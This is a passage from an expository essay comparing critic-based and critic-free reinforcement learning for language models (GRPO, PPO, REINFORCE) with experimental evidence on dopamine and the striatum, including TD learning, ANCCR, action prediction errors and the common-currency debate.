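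GRPO doesn't differentiate the reward, but a learner can still recover the reward's slope from rewards alone if the action is a continuous quantity with added noise and the reward is smooth. For example, suppose an action is a number a = m + noise, where the policy sets m, the noise is standard normal, and the reward is 3a. REINFORCE multiplies each reward by a − m, and the average of 3a(a − m) is 3, the slope of the reward.

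Real tokens don't meet the first condition. Asadulaev and colleagues bound the part of the backward signal that attention fails to carry past each token by a constant times √(H/log N), where H is the entropy (the policy's uncertainty about the token) and N is the vocabulary size. The bound is zero if the policy is certain. For an even choice between two tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the square root is about 0.25. The errors can add up over a long answer. They may also be largest where the policy is undecided, and those choices may determine whether the answer is correct.

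The treatment of the reward is a more serious problem. In a real GRPO update, the backward signal starts from the log-probabilities of the chosen tokens, multiplied by the answer's advantage. The equation that carries it back has the same form as the one for gₜ, but starts from a different quantity. Ordinary pretraining also sends log-probabilities back through attention, and it has no reward, so the shared form is weak evidence that the signal represents value. With one reward per answer, all the information about success in a GRPO update comes from the advantages. Credit for individual tokens becomes correct only over many answers, as it did for the rat's first turn under REINFORCE. The hypothesis gives no reason to expect the noise to be low enough for this to work.

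An experiment by Asadulaev and colleagues avoids both difficulties. They took 20 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, and trained each to copy a label (A, B, C or D) from the prompt. The reward was the probability of the correct label, which is smooth. They predicted each checkpoint's improvement by multiplying the strength of its usable value-gradient signal by its remaining room to improve. The rank correlation between predicted and actual improvement was about 0.60. A predictor that also included the starting reward had a correlation of 0.73 with the final reward, but the final reward includes the starting reward.

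This suggests a way to choose when to begin reinforcement learning. It provides little evidence about long reasoning, because copying one label does not require assigning credit across many steps. Asadulaev and colleagues call the setup partly toy-like.

### What remains of the critic after training

Because developers normally discard a separate PPO critic after training, it can use information that the policy will never have. Qi and colleagues let their critic see the reference answer, which they hide from the policy. Wei and colleagues also gave their critics extra information, including the hidden tests in the terminal tasks. A critic that relies on a reference answer would be of little use on a new question that doesn't have one.

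Training with PPO does not by itself give the released model a critic. A separate critic influences the policy only through the advantages. If λ is 1 and the advantages are not rescaled, the critic does not change the average update. When λ is below 1, the critic's mistakes can affect what the policy learns, and those effects remain after the critic is discarded.

Developers can keep the critic after training. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) describes a program that uses PPO's critic to guide a tree search while the model writes. The search explores several continuations and favours those with higher estimated value. The critic then guides action at run time, but this requires an added search program and extra computation.

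Shared weights make the separation less clean. If the policy and critic are two outputs of one network, training maximizes a combined objective:

J = J_policy + w J_value

where J_value rewards accurate value estimates and w sets their importance. The value term then changes layers that the policy also uses. Deleting the critic's output after training removes the step that turns internal features into an estimate, but leaves the features in place. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that features learned for either objective can help the other, although sharing also forces both to use the same training settings. It describes sharing as especially common in tasks with images. Some language-model developers share weights too: Wei and colleagues cite SAPO, a 2026 method for training agents.

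A shared critic is thus a direct reason to expect the released policy to contain information about value. The policy may not use this information to choose tokens, because the value term trains the network only to make an estimate available.

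## Evidence that the striatum and dopamine work as a critic

An animal keeps learning all its life, unlike most released language models, so if its brain has a critic, researchers should be able to observe it working. They would need to find a signal that predicts reward, a circuit that turns this signal into a TD error, and evidence that the error corrects the prediction.

### The original proposals

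The actor-critic account of the brain dates from the 1990s. In *A Model of How the Basal Ganglia Generate and Use Neural Signals That Predict Reinforcement*, Houk, Adams and Barto (1995) assigned the actor and the critic to different compartments of the striatum. In their model, small patches called striosomes were the critic, the matrix around them was the actor, and dopamine carried the reward prediction error to both. Striosome neurons would excite dopamine neurons quickly through an indirect route and inhibit them more slowly through a direct one. A cue that predicted reward would therefore cause a burst of dopamine, and the slower inhibition would cancel the response to the reward itself.

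This scheme conflicts with the more common division into a ventral critic and a dorsal actor, because the dorsal striatum contains striosomes too.

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) argued in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* that dopamine neurons signal the TD error. In monkeys, these neurons fired a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a monkey had learned that a cue predicted juice, the burst came at the cue and the juice caused none. If the juice failed to arrive, firing dropped at the moment it was due. This pattern after learning matches the TD errors for a guaranteed reward of 1 with no discounting, which are +1 at the cue, 0 at the reward and −1 if the reward is omitted. In mice, the response to a predicted reward usually shrinks without disappearing. Bech, Crochet and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* that this may be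 because mice judge time less precisely than monkeys or have had less training.

These recordings are evidence for the error, but they don't show where the critic is, because the prediction could reach the dopamine neurons from many places. One candidate is a group of inhibitory neurons beside them in the ventral tegmental area. According to Bech and colleagues, these neurons fire in line with the expected reward, hardly react when the reward is delivered, and subtract the expectation from the dopamine response. The chick experiments of Wen and colleagues are evidence for the striatum. They found some striatal neurons whose firing resembled the prediction and others whose firing resembled the target for updating it. A linear combination of these two signals matched the firing of midbrain neurons that resembled the TD error. But a match between recordings doesn't show that one group of cells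 drives the other.

### Brain imaging of the actor and the critic

The best-known evidence that people have a critic in the ventral striatum and an actor in the dorsal striatum comes from *Dissociable Roles of Ventral and Dorsal Striatum in Instrumental Conditioning* (O'Doherty et al., 2004). The study used functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. In one task, participants chose between images that led to juice with different probabilities. In the other, they saw images and received juice but made no choices. A critic can learn in both tasks, but an actor can learn only in the first.

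O'Doherty and colleagues then looked for brain activity that correlated with the prediction errors of a learning model. They found it in the ventral striatum in both tasks, and in the dorsal striatum only when participants were choosing.

The result fits the proposed division, but it doesn't show that the ventral striatum stores V(s), because it concerns the errors, which both parts receive. The dorsal striatum might be learning a value for each action instead of a policy, since that would also require errors only when there is a choice. Functional MRI can't easily settle this, because each measurement combines the activity of a great many neurons over several seconds.

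### A circuit that computes a temporal difference

Natural rewards activate much of the brain at once, which makes it hard to tell which connections produce the error. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) replaced the reward with direct stimulation of dopamine fibres. They used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light, and aimed the light at the lateral nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. In each mouse, the light released about as much dopamine as a drop of water did. One odor preceded the light on 75% of trials, and another never did.

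Over many days, the first odor began to cause a small release of dopamine. Dopamine dipped when the light did not come, and the response to the light shrank when the odor had predicted it. In a second group of mice, for which the light came half a second later, the dip came later too. Three control mice, whose dopamine neurons did not respond to light, showed none of these changes.

The odor response and the dip were only about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water, and an earlier group had not found them. But the odor response has some independent support. *Stimulation of VTA dopamine inputs to LH upregulates orexin neuronal activity* also describes a gradually growing dopamine response to a cue paired with stimulation.

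Campbell and colleagues next looked for the prediction used to compute these errors. The striatum has two main types of neuron, D1 and D2, named after their dopamine receptors. In the accumbens, D1 neurons came to respond more strongly to the predictive odor, and the response lasted through the trial. Neither D2 neurons nor recordings from the dorsal striatum showed this change. The D1 neurons also did not respond to the dopamine release itself. A value signal should behave like this, since it predicts a reward but does not react to its arrival.

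In the other half of the experiment, Campbell and colleagues tested whether D1 neurons could produce the errors. They stimulated these neurons with light in mice that had not learned the odor task. The dopamine neurons fired a burst that peaked within 50 to 100 milliseconds, followed by a delayed inhibition. A simple prediction would have been that they fire less, because D1 neurons are inhibitory and some connect directly to the ventral tegmental area.

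TD learning predicts this pattern if the activity of D1 neurons represents value. When there is no reward, the error is γV(s′) − V(s). Suppose γ is 0.9 and the value over five steps is 0, 1, 1, 1, 0. The errors are then +0.9, −0.1, −0.1 and −1. If the circuit computed only the change in value, the two middle errors would be 0.

The mice's dopamine rose when steady stimulation began, settled below its normal level, and dropped further when the stimulation ended. Stronger stimulation lowered the level in the middle more, as the term (γ − 1)V requires. Stimulation that grew gradually and then stopped caused mainly a dip at the end. Stimulation that began strongly and faded caused a burst of dopamine and then a long dip.

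Neurons act in continuous time, so the equation needs a continuous form. Over a short interval Δ, the discount is γ^Δ, or approximately 1 + Δ ln γ. Substituting this into the TD error and dividing by Δ gives

δ(t) = dV/dt + V ln γ

Campbell and colleagues fitted a smoothed version of this equation to the recordings. On held-out data it explained 81% of the variation in dopamine release and 69% of the variation in the firing of dopamine neurons. Fixing γ at 1, which leaves only the derivative, made the fit worse, and more complex models fit no better than the smoothed equation.

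The fit also estimates γ at about 0.53 per second. At that rate, a reward one second away counts for 53% of its value, and a reward ten seconds away for 0.2%. One earlier estimate from dopamine neurons was similar, at 0.56, but another was about 0.9. Campbell and colleagues propose that the balance between the burst and the later inhibition sets the discount factor in each dopamine neuron. This could help explain why some animals are more patient than others, though the researchers did not test the link with behavior.

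They did test the circuit's role with a real reward. Six mice learned that an odor predicted water, and the experimenters then silenced the lateral accumbens with a drug. Dopamine neurons responded much more to predicted water, about the same to unpredicted water, and less to the odor. Removing V(s) from the error should have just these effects. But the mice still distinguished the rewarded odor from the unrewarded one, so something outside the lateral accumbens must have kept at least part of what they had learned.

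The experiments with light support a learning loop in which dopamine strengthens D1 responses to a cue, and a change in those responses then produces a new dopamine signal. They are the strongest evidence so far for a critic in the ventral striatum, but weaker evidence for an actor in the dorsal striatum, where it is usually placed. When Campbell and colleagues stimulated D1 neurons in two parts of the dorsal striatum, they found the same sequence of excitation and inhibition. If those neurons hold only a policy, it is unclear why dopamine neurons should respond to their activity as if it were a value. Campbell and colleagues suggest that several regions run the same learning algorithm on different inputs.

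The circuit's wiring is also uncertain. The burst implies that D1 neurons inhibit other inhibitory cells, which then inhibit the dopamine neurons less. This could happen inside the midbrain or through a longer route, and the proposal resembles the fast and slow pathways of Houk and colleagues. In the news report *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (2026), Mesa quotes two neuroscientists outside the team. Kauê Costa noted that the learning experiment measured facial movements and did not show that stimulation changes choices. The mice were also awake, so other regions could have contributed. Nathaniel Daw, who considers the study strong support for the prediction-error model, said that it is still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value and where the error signals go.

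### Choices made for dopamine

*VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025) describes a second experiment, in which mice did make choices, by turning a wheel left or right. One direction produced a tone on 70% of trials and the other on 10%, and the better direction switched without warning. After the tone, a mouse could lick a dry spout to receive one second of light stimulation of its dopamine neurons. The team recorded 5,109 individual neurons in the striatum of eight mice.

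They first fitted several learning models to the choices. Q-learning keeps a value for each action and updates the value of the chosen one:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a))

The average learning rate was 0.24, so a choice's value would rise from 0.5 to 0.62 after the tone and fall from 0.5 to 0.38 without it. The alternatives were REINFORCE and an actor-critic model, and all the models fitted about equally well. When Pan-Vazquez and colleagues generated artificial choices from each model, their analysis could not reliably identify which model had produced them. The researchers used a version of Q-learning for the later analyses because its fit was slightly better.

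The neural recordings provide only limited evidence of a critic. The activity of about 20% of the striatal neurons varied with the Q-learning values. But REINFORCE also increases the preference for an action after success and decreases it after failure, and the two models' decision variables were similar from trial to trial. A neuron that appears to follow the difference between two Q-values could therefore be following the policy's preference. The neural signals for overall expected reward do not require bootstrapping either, because each trial has only one decision and a running average of recent rewards could provide a similar number.

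The locations of these signals were also unexpected. On the standard account, the accumbens should represent the value of the situation, while the dorsal striatum represents which action is better. The strongest signals for both were in the middle section of the caudoputamen, the large region that makes up most of a mouse's dorsal striatum. There, 27.3% of neurons carried information about action values, compared with 13.6% in the accumbens. The accumbens had the weakest action-value signals even though it is the main target of the stimulated dopamine neurons. A version of the ventral–dorsal division did appear within the middle caudoputamen, where the value of the situation was more prominent towards the lower, inner side and the relative value of the actions towards the upper, outer side.

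Pan-Vazquez and colleagues explain the result by suggesting that the mice seemed to be working for the tone. After a tone, mice were just as likely to repeat their choice whether or not they had collected the stimulation. In another group, the stimulation came immediately after the choice, and removing the tone sharply reduced performance. Dopamine may have made the tone valuable, perhaps in the accumbens, where 55.9% of neurons responded to the tone. The tone could then act as a reward for learning in the caudoputamen.

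In this scheme, the learned value of the tone evaluates the actions, much as the standard critic does, but the expected reward on each trial, V(s), does not train the action values. The scheme might apply less well to ordinary rewards, because food and water also activate dopamine neurons in the substantia nigra, which project directly to the dorsal striatum and may reinforce actions without an intermediate cue. The mice in this experiment had also learned the wheel task with sugar water before the researchers switched to dopamine stimulation, so the stimulation maintained the changing values but did not teach the whole task.

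Both experiments suggest that dopamine can create value signals in the striatum, but they don't establish that the striatum needs dopamine to have them. *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* found that, in mice trained to expect different rewards, the striatum still represented average value after long-term destruction of its dopamine inputs. Those values may have come from elsewhere, such as the cortex. Some dopamine signals may also be unrelated to value, so evidence for a critic in the accumbens does not necessarily apply to the whole striatum.

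### The causal-learning alternative

*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) proposed the main rival to the TD account, a model called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations". In this model, when a reward arrives, the animal checks its memory for events that came before it. It treats a cue as a possible cause if the cue precedes rewards more often than chance would predict.

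The first part of the calculation appears in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*. Each cue leaves a memory trace that fades. The model keeps a running average of the trace's strength at moments of reward, M_reward, and another of its strength at all times, M_baseline. The association between cue and reward is

M_reward − M_baseline

The animal can turn this backward association into a prediction by using Bayes' rule:

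P(reward after cue) = P(cue before reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

Suppose a cue occurs 100 times and ten rewards occur, each preceded by the cue. The backward probability, that the cue preceded a given reward, is 100%. The forward probability, that reward follows the cue, is 100% × 10/100 = 10%. An animal using ANCCR can therefore predict reward without using a TD error to train the prediction. In this model, dopamine signals that an event matters enough for the animal to learn its cause.

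Jeong and colleagues compared the theories in eleven tests, measuring dopamine in the core of the accumbens. The result that may be hardest for TD learning to explain came from a simple test. Mice with no laboratory experience received drops of sugar water at random times, on average every 12 seconds. If dopamine signals prediction error, the first drops should cause the largest response, because they are the least expected, and the response should then fall slightly. ANCCR predicts a growing response, because the estimated rate of reward starts near zero. The response grew in every mouse. The mice had licked eagerly from the first drop, so the growth is unlikely to be explained by them slowly learning that sugar is good.

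In another test, one cue predicted a second cue, which predicted sugar water, and light suppressed the mice's dopamine neurons from the second cue until the reward. In the TD simulations, this suppression prevented learning and made the dopamine response to the first cue strongly negative. But all the real mice learned, and their dopamine response to the first cue became positive.

TD learning depends heavily on how the animal divides its experience into states, and this is the main point of dispute. Jeong and colleagues ruled out conventional choices of states, but acknowledged that they could not rule out every possible choice. They consider this freedom to choose states a weakness because it makes the theory hard to disprove.

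The most detailed reply is *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025). Mice first learned that an odor, A, led to water 75% of the time. Some mice then received extra water between these trials with no warning, while others received the same extra water after a different odor, C. In both groups, the chance of water was 75% on trials with A and 50% on trials without it, a difference of 25 percentage points.

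In one group, unannounced extra water reduced both licking and the dopamine response to A. In the other group, odor C announced the extra water, and licking stayed the same while the dopamine response fell much less. Qian and colleagues tried about 21,000 combinations of settings for ANCCR, and none reproduced this difference.

TD learning can explain it through the value of the waiting period before odor A. The dopamine response at A's onset is approximately γV(A) − V(waiting). Unannounced water can arrive at any moment while the mouse waits, so it raises V(waiting) and reduces the response. If the extra water comes only after odor C, it is further in the future, so discounting makes its effect smaller. This explanation needs suitable states for the waiting period, which Qian and colleagues first designed by hand. But when they trained a small neural network with TD errors, it learned similar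 states from the odors and rewards alone. This partly answers the complaint that the states are arbitrary, although the experiment does not address the growing response to random sugar water.

Some findings fit both theories. ANCCR can explain the changes in dopamine reported by Garr, Cheng and Jeong (2024) in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*, and Qian and colleagues found that their TD models could too.

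In reply, the ANCCR researchers argue in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026) that mice may treat two odors that lead to the same reward as partly interchangeable. If so, water announced by odor C would help preserve the association with odor A. With this assumption, ANCCR can account for the results of Qian and colleagues, but it also gains some of the flexibility that its supporters criticize in TD models.

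Their own experiment used two tones, A and B, each followed by sugar water half the time. Mice that then heard A without reward soon stopped licking, but they relearned within a few trials when the rewards returned. ANCCR attributes this fast recovery to the backward association, which can change only when a reward arrives, so it predicts that rewards without A will erase the memory. Another group heard A without reward for five days, then spent days hearing only B, which was still rewarded half the time. After a period with no rewards for either tone, this group relearned A slowly and B quickly.

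In a related version that mixed unrewarded A trials with B trials, suppressing dopamine neurons when B's reward arrived protected the memory of A. These findings count against models in which the animal assigns the old memory to a hidden context and leaves it unchanged. The neural network of Qian and colleagues also failed to reproduce the difference in relearning seen in mice given the mixed trials. A TD model with different states might still succeed.

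Vijay Namboodiri, who leads the ANCCR work, told Mesa that the circuit found by Campbell and colleagues does not "totally rule out" his model, since ANCCR also involves a difference between the current state and the previous one. The experiment does leave room for other interpretations. Campbell and colleagues chose the stimulation patterns, so the dopamine response shows what the circuit does with D1 activity, but not what that activity normally represents. However, the TD account needs fewer additions, because the measured circuit compares signals over a short time, whereas ANCCR also needs long-run averages of how often cues and rewards occur. Those averages would have to reach the dopamine neurons from D1 neurons or from some other input.

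## How brains also learn without values

TD learning and ANCCR are competing theories of how an animal learns to predict reward. REINFORCE and GRPO improve a policy without storing such a prediction, and some neuroscientists think that parts of the brain can do the same.

Researchers have used the term "value-free" for two kinds of learning that are easy to confuse. One claim is that the brain can adjust its actions directly from reward, without storing a value for each situation or action. The other is that some dopamine signals do not depend on reward and strengthen whatever the animal just did. Unlike this second kind of learning, a REINFORCE-type learner needs a reward for every update.

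### Learning to collect water

The main evidence for adjusting actions directly comes from *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (Coddington, Lindo and Dudman, 2023). Untrained, thirsty mice heard a half-second tone, and a drop of sweetened water arrived one second after the tone ended. Experiments with such a gap are called trace conditioning. The water came whatever the mice did, but over 800 trials they got faster at collecting it, because they started licking before it arrived and reacted more quickly when it did.

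Coddington and colleagues fitted two simple models, with the same number of adjustable settings, to the early licking of nine mice. One model learned values from TD errors. The other was a form of REINFORCE that changed the tendency to lick, p, in proportion to

(r − b)(1 − p)

where r depends on how quickly the mouse collected the water and b is a running average of recent results, one of the baselines that Williams suggested. REINFORCE fitted better, by about 250 units of log-likelihood per mouse. Over roughly 1,000 trials, this means that it made the licking on a typical trial about 1.3 times as probable as the value model did.

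The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of storing values, because the models also learned from different signals. The value model learned from the water itself, while REINFORCE learned from the speed of collection, which varied from trial to trial and may have been more informative. Behavior alone often can't show whether an animal stores values. In Pan-Vazquez and colleagues' wheel-turning experiment, models with and without stored values fitted the mice's choices about equally well.

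A theoretical argument also supports the simpler model. Bennett, Niv and Langdon proposed in *Value-free reinforcement learning* (2021) that direct policy learning is a minimal model of operant behavior, meaning actions that an animal learns through their consequences. If a policy alone can explain what an animal does, the claim that it also stores values needs separate evidence. This is a good reason to test the simpler model first, but brains may still store values. The circuit experiments of Campbell and colleagues provide that kind of separate evidence.

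### Dopamine as a learning rate

Coddington and colleagues then built a more detailed model, ACTR, in which a small neural network controls simulated licking. The change to each internal connection is a product:

ΔW = η β e (R − R̄)

Here η is a fixed step size, e measures how much the connection recently contributed to changes in the network's output, and R − R̄ is performance on this trial minus its recent average. Dopamine sets β, which is always positive, so dopamine can change the size of an update but can't reverse its direction. In the actor-critic account, dopamine would supply the error itself.

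ACTR has no separate critic. When it calculates R, it subtracts the network's output at the moment the water arrives, so the policy's readiness to lick also serves as the expectation of how well the trial will go. The simulated dopamine signal depends on the animal's reaction to the water and on the change in its policy at that moment. The signal still came to respond less to expected rewards than to unexpected ones, as real dopamine neurons do, although the model never calculates a reward prediction error. This pattern in real neurons is therefore weaker evidence for a critic than it first appears.

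Most experiments that stimulate dopamine neurons can't show whether dopamine sets the learning rate or signals an error, because extra dopamine after a success should speed up learning in either case. Coddington and colleagues designed one that could, using light to roughly double the dopamine response to water. Five mice received the extra dopamine only on trials when they had licked just before the water came, and six only on trials when they had not.

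The design relies on a difference between the two kinds of trial. A mouse that is already licking is well prepared, so chance variations mostly make the trial go worse than expected, and the error tends to be negative. If the mouse has not prepared, they mostly make the trial go better than expected.

Suppose the error on a trial with licking is −0.1. If dopamine sets the learning rate, doubling that rate changes the update to −0.2, and the mouse will lick less in future. If dopamine carries the error, an extra burst might raise −0.1 to +0.4, and the mouse will lick more. The mice that received extra dopamine after licking came to lick less before the water, and those that received it after not licking came to lick more. Of the five models the team compared, which did not include ANCCR, only the one with dopamine as a learning rate predicted both effects.

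Among the nine unstimulated mice, those with the largest dopamine responses to water in the first 100 trials later prepared least for the water and collected it most slowly. This correlation is also evidence against the responses being the errors that drove learning, because larger errors should have sped up learning.

Much stronger stimulation had the opposite effect in another four mice. Longer and brighter light after licking made them lick more, as if dopamine now carried a positive error. Coddington and colleagues note that many laboratories use stimulation this strong. In one of their own experiments, it released about five times as much dopamine as a reward did. Some of the earlier evidence that the brain uses dopamine to learn values may therefore come from unnaturally large signals.

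In that experiment, a flash of light predicted the stimulation, with no water. After about 750 trials, the flash caused a dopamine response in the mice that received the strong stimulation, but no measurable response in the ten mice whose stimulation was about the size of a reward. Campbell and colleagues later found a cue response about 5% as large as a response to water. That would be about 0.05 on the scale used here, where the standard error was 0.2, so Coddington and colleagues could easily have missed it.

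The stimulation experiment is good evidence that normal amounts of dopamine can set the learning rate early in training. It is weaker evidence about whether the brain stores values, because a critic could supply the error by another route while dopamine only scaled it.

A later study shows how the two issues can be separated. Grima and colleagues (2026), in *A global dopaminergic learning rate enables adaptive foraging across many options*, let thirsty mice explore an arena about two metres across with six water sources, some of which gave water more often than others. Within tens of minutes, the mice were dividing their visits in proportion to how often each source gave water. The model that reproduced this behavior used a single learning rate for all six sources, and that rate changed during the session. Dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens followed this rate, and changing the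 dopamine signal with light sped up or slowed down learning as the model predicted.

But the model is based on Q-learning and keeps a running estimate of the reward at each source, as Grima explains in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre interview *Neuroscience FoMO* (2025). The study therefore supports the idea that dopamine acts as a learning rate, but it assumes stored values. It also comes from the same laboratory as the licking experiments. In other recordings, dopamine release in the accumbens matched reward prediction errors and did not vary with the learning rate.

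### Dopamine that ignores reward

The tail of the striatum, its rearmost part, receives signals from the auditory cortex and has its own supply of dopamine. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025), mice poked their noses into a central port and heard a burst of mostly high or mostly low tones, which indicated whether water was available on the left or the right. When the researchers destroyed this part of the striatum, or only its dopamine supply, before training, mice learned more slowly and never became as accurate.

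Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when a mouse turned towards the side opposite the recording site, even if no sound had played or the mouse was just exploring an open arena. Greenstreet and colleagues proposed that the signal is an action prediction error, the difference between the action taken and how strongly the animal's situation predicted it. If a sound predicts a left turn with a strength of 0.9, turning left causes an error of only 0.1. The researchers compared the tail with the ventral striatum, where dopamine should signal a reward prediction error.

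| Change in the task | Dopamine in the tail, at the turn | Dopamine in the ventral striatum |
|---|---|---|
| Training continues | Shrinks | Response to the sound grows, after an early fall |
| Mouse made the same turn the last time it heard the sound | Smaller | Larger response to the sound |
| New sound (white noise) calls for a familiar turn | Larger | Smaller response to the sound |
| Water is unexpectedly tripled or left out | No significant change | Changes like a reward prediction error |
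| One port starts to give three times as much water | No significant change | Changes like a reward prediction error |

A plain movement signal would not shrink with practice, and changes in the speed and angle of the turns explained little of the decline. Models based on novelty or the salience of the sound also failed to match the whole pattern.

The team then tested whether this dopamine could drive learning. They stimulated its release in the tail of the striatum in one hemisphere as mice at the central port heard a sound that called for a turn to the opposite side. This had no immediate effect on the choice, but over the session the mice became more likely to turn that way. The same stimulation at the side ports, where water arrived, had no effect, and mice did not come to prefer a place where they received it. After a larger natural dopamine response, a mouse was also more likely to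 repeat its choice and followed a path more similar to its previous one.

Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the tail also responds to threats, such as puffs of air, and Greenstreet and colleagues saw threat responses in some of their own mice. They suggest that separate groups of dopamine neurons may carry the movement and threat signals.

Even dopamine in the accumbens, where the proposed critic is usually located, can respond to errors unrelated to reward. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which rats received pairs of neutral cues, A then B and C then D, with no food. Dopamine responses to all four cues faded with repetition, but the responses to B and D, which the rats could predict, faded faster and further. When the researchers reversed the order in another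 group of five rats, the responses to B and D returned at once. This pattern resembles a prediction error for sensory events. In a later phase with food, the same dopamine signals also behaved like reward prediction errors, so the finding adds to the standard account but does not rule out the critic.

### The link to policy gradients

An action prediction error also appears inside REINFORCE. Suppose a policy gives each action a score, h(s, a), and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, as language models do:

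π(a|s) = exp h(s, a) / Σ_c exp h(s, c)

Taking logarithms gives

log π(a|s) = h(s, a) − log Σ_c exp h(s, c)

The derivative with respect to the chosen action's score is 1 − π(a|s). This is 1 for the action taken, minus the probability that the policy gave it. For every other action c, the derivative is 0 − π(c|s), which is again what happened minus what the policy predicted. The REINFORCE update to the chosen action's score is therefore

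Δh(s, a) = α (G − b)(1 − π(a|s))

The last two factors measure how well things went and how surprising the action was. The licking model of Coddington and colleagues has the same form.

If G − b is fixed at 1, only the action prediction error remains. The learner then treats every action as equally successful and imitates its own past behavior. Language models learn the same way in pretraining, except that they imitate other people's text. The update to the score of the actual next token is proportional to 1 minus that token's probability. GRPO multiplies the same term by the answer's advantage.

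A learner that copies only itself has no reason to improve. Suppose it turns left 90% of the time and right 10%. Each left turn raises the score for left by 0.1α, and each right turn lowers it by 0.9α. The average change is

0.9 × 0.1α − 0.1 × 0.9α = 0

The same identity lets REINFORCE subtract a baseline without adding bias. The learner can still drift towards one action by chance, but reward doesn't influence which one. Greenstreet and colleagues found the same limitation in simulations, where their model kept choosing left and right at random when it had only action prediction errors to learn from.

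The full model adds an ordinary actor and critic, which learn from reward prediction errors. The tail copies the whole animal's choices, including the actor's improvements. If the animal now turns left 80% of the time after a high tone, but the tail predicts a left turn with a strength of only 0.6, the average error is 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2, so the tail's prediction rises. The combined model learned faster than the actor and critic alone because the tail strengthened choices that were already mostly correct.

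In the model, the actor's connections also fade when reward prediction errors are small, so control gradually passes to the tail. The mice showed signs of the same transfer. Silencing neurons in the tail had no significant effect early in training, but the effect grew consistently once mice chose correctly more than about 65% of the time. In expert mice, silencing the tail impaired performance, while silencing the dorsomedial striatum did not. A reward signal may thus be necessary for learning a skill but have little direct role in performing it.

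Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig proposed a system of this kind in *Habits without values* (2019), in which repetition strengthens a habit whatever its outcome. An animal that learns this way should continue a habit for a while even after the reward has lost its value or the rules have changed, as animals often do. The advantage is stability. Greenstreet and colleagues note that the corresponding part of the striatum in monkeys retains learned associations for more than 100 days without reinforcement.

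A REINFORCE update multiplies the reward term by the action prediction error at the same connection. In the model of Greenstreet and colleagues, the reward and action prediction errors train separate parts of the striatum and never multiply each other, so the mathematical link doesn't mean that the brain runs REINFORCE. Their results support a reward-free teaching signal, but they are not evidence for learning directly from reward without a critic. If anything, they suggest that the two systems depend on each other, since the tail of the striatum can learn useful habits only after another system has learned which actions work.

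### The dispute over a common currency

Many economists and neuroscientists think that people choose by giving each option a value on a single scale, a common currency for comparing goods as different as food, money and safety. Hayden and Niv reject this as a general account of choice. Niv also co-wrote the theoretical case for policy learning. Sripada (2026) describes Hayden and Niv's arguments and replies to them in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*.

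One of their arguments is that a policy learned with policy gradients stores tendencies to act, which "cannot be read out as action values". In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, the best policy is to play each move a third of the time, but a third is not the value of any move.

Suppose one tap gives a single drop of water and another gives two. A policy-gradient learner ends up almost always choosing the second. It ends up with the same policy if the taps give ten and twenty drops instead, so nobody could tell from the policy alone which pair of taps it had learned from. A learner with stored values would store values of 1 and 2 in the first case and 10 and 20 in the second.

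Sripada first replies that an optimal policy does contain information about value, because it indicates which actions have the highest expected value. That is true, but Sripada's own definition requires a common currency to represent how large the values are or how much they differ, and the policy for the taps represents neither.

His other reply is more convincing. Policy-gradient learning makes actions more or less likely according to the total reward that followed, so it has to combine different kinds of reward into a single number. If an animal finds food but narrowly escapes a predator, that number has to reflect both events. Sripada concludes that policy-gradient and actor-critic methods use a common currency while learning, although they need not use one to choose actions.

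In reinforcement learning terms, this common currency is the return, G, not the value estimate, V(s). GRPO needs only the return. DeepSeek-R1's training, for example, combined correctness and format into a single reward for each answer, without a critic. Sripada therefore shows that learning from several kinds of reward needs a common scale, but not that the brain stores a value for each option, which Hayden and Niv deny. The two sides' disagreement over policy gradients is mainly about what to call a value.

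They disagree more substantially about how the brain chooses between its own systems. Suppose a planning system estimates that option A is worth 12 and option B is worth 4, while a learned policy favours B without estimating values. The two outputs have no common scale. Sripada suggests that the brain can instead value the systems, according to their past accuracy, speed and effort. In experiments by Kool, Gershman and Cushman, people planned more when the stakes were higher, but only if planning improved their results. A fixed rule of planning more whenever rewards are larger would not predict this.

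Sripada gives a similar answer to the argument from heuristics, or shortcuts for making decisions. Someone choosing a car might rule out every car without a particular safety feature, then every car above a certain price, and never calculate an overall value for any of them. He accepts that this person does not choose between the cars by value, but argues that people learn which shortcuts are worth using in which situations.

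This makes the common currency plausible for some choices between systems, but not all. In the model of Greenstreet and colleagues, control passes from the actor to the tail because the actor's connections fade, and nothing compares the worth of the two systems. Earlier models, including Miller and colleagues', used a separate arbiter to switch control. The tail may also be an exception to the common currency during learning, since its teaching signal does not depend on reward. Sripada allows for exceptions, and mentions habits based on how often an action was taken before as an alternative way to choose.

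Brain imaging provides the most direct evidence on whether the brain stores values. Activity in the ventral striatum and part of the prefrontal cortex rises with the expected value of many kinds of goods, and it predicts which ones people choose. This is hard to explain if the brain uses reward only to adjust a policy. But like the activity of the neurons that Pan-Vazquez and colleagues recorded, this activity during a choice might instead reflect the strength of a preference that a policy has already learned.

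## How GRPO and dopamine neurons scale their errors

A learner that combines several kinds of reward into one number can still scale that number differently in different situations. GRPO does this by dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, and dopamine neurons seem to do something similar. But the two signals differ in where the expected reward comes from and when that expectation forms.

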